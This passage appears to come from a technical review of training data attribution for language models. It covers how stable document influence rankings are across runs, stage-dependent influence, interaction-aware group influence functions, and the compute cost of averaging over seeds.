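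Poor estimation can't explain this. The estimates for the windows with large batches, with extra damping and with a newer optimizer called Muon each predicted the results of retraining in their own window well, with an LDS of at least 0.84. But the estimates differed on which blocks mattered.

This finding is most serious for forecasts made before training, because any practical reference run differs from the target run in some way. If changing only the batch size scrambles the ranking, changing the model size and training length probably will too.

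Patterns for whole families of data did carry over. While the model was beginning to solve problems, worked examples and isolated sums were more than twice as common among the most helpful 5 per cent of blocks as in the data overall. They were just as common among the most harmful 5 per cent, so the pattern shows which kinds of text move the loss most, but not whether they help on balance.

To find that out, the researchers removed each family in turn and trained for eight passes over what remained, using three seeds.

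| Removed from training | Share of the most helpful 5% of blocks, relative to share of the data | Test problems solved after removal (out of 200) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worked examples | 2.6 | 0 |
| Isolated sums | 2.1 | 126 |
| Code | 1.4 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.2 | 144 |
| Random blocks | Not applicable | 148 |

Ranking the four families by share gives the same order as ranking them by how much damage their removal did. The two orders would match by chance one time in 24, and the worked examples had the same format as the test, so this evidence is encouraging but not strong. It suggests that a developer could use another run to forecast the value of a type of document, even when the ranking of individual documents is useless.

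### Why runs diverge

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how small a change can lead training to a different result. They copied a network partway through training, changed the copy's weights slightly, and trained both versions on the same batches in the same order. For a small image classifier, changing a single weight at the start of training produced a high loss barrier between the finished models.

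This extreme sensitivity did not last long. Half a per cent of the way through training, the same changes produced much lower barriers. By the halfway point, only changes about a tenth as large as the initial weights produced any barrier. Speck and Shepard's twin runs fit this pattern. The changed row came about 2 per cent of the way through training, and the resulting barrier was only 3 per cent as high as the one between runs with different seeds.

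An example in the first few batches changes far more than one weight, so its effect in a particular run may be practically unpredictable. Kwok and colleagues found that longer warm-up, larger batches and wider, shallower networks reduced training's sensitivity to small early changes, while Adam and weight decay increased it. No combination they tried removed it entirely. They did not pre-train a language model, but in their fine-tuning tests, more pre-training sometimes made language models less stable.

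The distance between their two copies did not grow exponentially, unlike the vector in *MathaMAGICal*. A derivative describes an infinitely small change, which can keep growing by the same percentage at every step, but the real difference between two models eventually grows more slowly. The experiments used different networks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the enormous scores mostly come from the linear approximation rather than from enormous effects.

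### When there is no single ranking

If a document's effect varies between training runs, the best way to rank documents depends on whether the developer will train one model or train many and keep the best. *F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) describes two suspect documents. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Removing the second raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and has no effect in the rest, so the average gain is the same. A developer who will train only once can rely only on the gain from removing the first, but one who will train many models and keep the best should remove the second.

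Panda and colleagues define influence by how easily an observer could tell from a run's outcome whether the document was in the training data. If α is the chance of a false alarm and β the chance of missing a real difference, then

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. They argue that one value of μ is enough for a long training run because it combines many similar small updates, much as a sum of many random numbers approaches a bell curve.

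Suppose a document shifts the average outcome by a tenth of the standard deviation between seeds, so μ is 0.1. An observer who accepts a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would detect the document from a single run about 6 per cent of the time.

Their estimator uses only one training run. At many checkpoints, it compares the gradient alignment of batches that contain the document with that of batches that don't. They tested it by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on data that included 50 responses slanted against Joe Biden. The top fifth of its ranking contained over 60 per cent of the slanted responses, compared with 44 per cent for LESS. Its scores also varied 64 per cent less across three seeds, relative to their size.

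Stable scores can still be inaccurate, since a method that gave every document the same score would be perfectly stable. Checkpoints from one run can't show how a document would affect a model with different starting weights.

However, Nguyen and colleagues found some pairs of training and test examples whose relationship did not depend on the seed or the batches. Such pairs were rare, and the researchers recommend trusting attribution scores only for them. A forecaster could look for these pairs by scoring documents in several reference runs and keeping only the scores that are consistent.

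### The stage of training

Some of the variation in a document's effect follows a pattern set by what the model has already learned. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a tiny network to list the features of animals and plants. The network learned broad categories before narrow ones. Training on "dog" improved its predictions for "sparrow" while it was learning to separate animals from plants, but made them worse when it began to separate mammals from birds.

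Retraining without "dog" showed the same reversal. The researchers also removed examples for only part of the run, and this had the greatest effect when the estimated influence peaked.

Their theory measures influence by how the losses on two examples vary together over many plausible settings of the weights. When the two losses fall together, training on one example helps with the other. During a transition, the plausible settings divide between an old solution and a new one. If p is the probability of the new solution, and dᵢ and dⱼ are the differences in the two examples' losses between the solutions, the transition adds

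p(1 − p) dᵢdⱼ

to the covariance. This is greatest when p is one half. If each loss differs by 1 nat, the addition is 0.25 halfway through the transition but only 0.09 when p is 0.1. If the new solution is better for one example and worse for the other, the product is negative, so training on one example can start to harm the other.

In the Pythia language models, the estimated influence between opening and closing delimiters, such as brackets, changed from helpful to harmful early in training. For tokens that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, the estimated influence strengthened until about step 30,000 and then weakened. Both results are averages over classes of tokens. In a separate training experiment, giving such patterns more weight just as the model began to learn them sped up learning more than doing so earlier.

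Lee and colleagues warn that a document's positive and negative contributions at different stages of training may cancel in an unrolled score. If the run uses the document throughout training, the developer wants this total anyway, but the cancellation is a problem if the target run uses the document at only one stage.

The size of a document's effect also depends on the stage of training at which it appears. In the four *MathaMAGICal* windows, the typical effect of removing 1 per cent of the blocks fell by a factor of 44 from the earliest window to the latest. The loss fell by a factor of about 600, so the effect grew relative to the remaining loss.

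*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* follows these changes across 18 Pythia-type runs. It scores an example by how much its update reduces the squared distance between the current weights and the final ones:

2Δₖ · (θ_T − θₜ) − Δₖ · Δₜ

where Δₖ is the example's share of the update and Δₜ is the whole update. In a model with 1.4 billion weights, no more than about 1 per cent of examples moved the weights away from their final values during most of the first 70,000 steps. Near the end of the 143,000-step run, 8 to 10 per cent did. Text that a larger finished model found hard to predict scored relatively well in the middle of training, but had little advantage early or late.

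The shift from literary to scientific text appeared across seeds, except in one run that trained badly. Changing the data order altered the pattern somewhat more than changing the starting weights did. A developer may therefore be able to predict when a broad kind of text will matter, even though rankings of individual documents vary between runs. Some changes came later in smaller models, so a score from halfway through a proxy's training may correspond to an earlier point in the target run.

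A training example can move the weights towards their final values without improving the model. When the researchers used a score like TracIn's, based on loss in a particular subject, they did not consistently find the same shift. Their measure also assumes plain SGD, although the models were trained with an adaptive optimizer.

### Documents that work together

Adding up individual scores can fail even when each score is correct. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, estimate the change in held-out loss from adding a group S as

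−(1/N) ∇L · u_S + (1/2N²) u_SᵀCu_S

Here N is the number of training examples, C is the Hessian of the held-out loss, and u_S is the sum of H⁻¹g over the group, as in the classical influence function. The expression before the plus sign is the usual sum of individual scores. The rest includes an interaction for every pair of examples. This interaction is positive when the two examples change the model in similar ways and are therefore partly redundant, and negative when they complement each other.

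For example, suppose each of two documents would lower the loss by 0.08 if added alone. Adding both lowers the loss by 0.12 if their interaction is 0.04, and by 0.20 if it is −0.04.

The researchers removed groups of similar examples from six small models and retrained them. Including the interactions raised the correlation between predicted and measured effects by up to 0.67. They then used Llama-3.1-8B to choose 5 per cent of a pool of 270,000 instruction-tuning examples for each of seven tasks. These are the results after fine-tuning, averaged over five seeds:

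| Selection method | Average score on seven tasks | Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 63.0 | 46.8 |
| Highest individual scores | 57.3 | 19.4 |
| Scores with interactions | 66.9 | 52.7 |

If a selection of high-scoring examples does worse than a random one, this suggests that the examples' combined effect isn't the sum of their individual scores. In a test with handwritten digits, choosing the images with the highest individual scores produced small selections dominated by a few digits. A developer can therefore check the top of a ranking for near-copies and missing topics before training on it. Accounting for interactions between examples doesn't always work best. On GSM8K, two methods that selected text only by its similarity to the task reached about 58 per cent accuracy.

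Interactions between stages of training are harder to detect. *MathaMAGICal* includes an 86-million-weight model trained on code and another trained on web text. Neither could solve any of the arithmetic problems at first. After the same 800 steps of arithmetic training, the model trained on code solved 130 problems and the other solved 26. The comparison seems to use one run of each kind, but the difference is large.

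Scores from windows within the arithmetic course were almost perfect for both models, with an LDS above 0.99. But they did not measure the code's effect, because the models had been trained on the code before the windows began. Restricting first-order scores to a window can therefore make them accurate while leaving out the most valuable data.

### What a better estimator could not fix

Better formulas and more computation can reduce errors from the optimizer, the linear approximation and missing interactions, but a document's effect will still vary between runs. Suppose each document's effect in a run is its average effect plus an independent deviation specific to that run. If the effects in two runs have a correlation of ρ, even a perfect forecast of the average effects would have a correlation of only √ρ with the effects in one new run. For a ρ of 0.05, which is within the range that *MathaMAGICal*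 found between seeds, that correlation would be 0.22.

Averaging over seeds helps if the aim is to predict the average effect. With exact scores from R reference runs, the correlation between the averaged scores and the true average effects is

√[Rρ / (1 + (R − 1)ρ)]

| Reference runs | Correlation with the average effects | Correlation with the effects in one new run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
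| 20 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.20 |

These figures are for reference runs that differ from the target only in their seeds, so a smaller proxy would do worse. They also depend heavily on ρ, which nobody has measured for complete pre-training runs. If ρ is zero, there are no differences in average effect to find, so averaging will not help.

Some theory supports predicting the average over training runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues study how the distribution of outcomes over training runs depends on the data. They show that, in this approach, classical influence functions are a limit of unrolling, without the usual assumption that the loss is convex.

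Averaging over seeds is impractical because it takes so much compute. Each replay takes three to five times as much compute as a training run, so scores from 20 reference runs would take 60 to 100 times as much as training the proxy once. If the proxy takes a hundredth as much compute as the target, that is 60 to 100 per cent of the compute for the target run. Someone would also first have to find a way to make full-length replays reliable.
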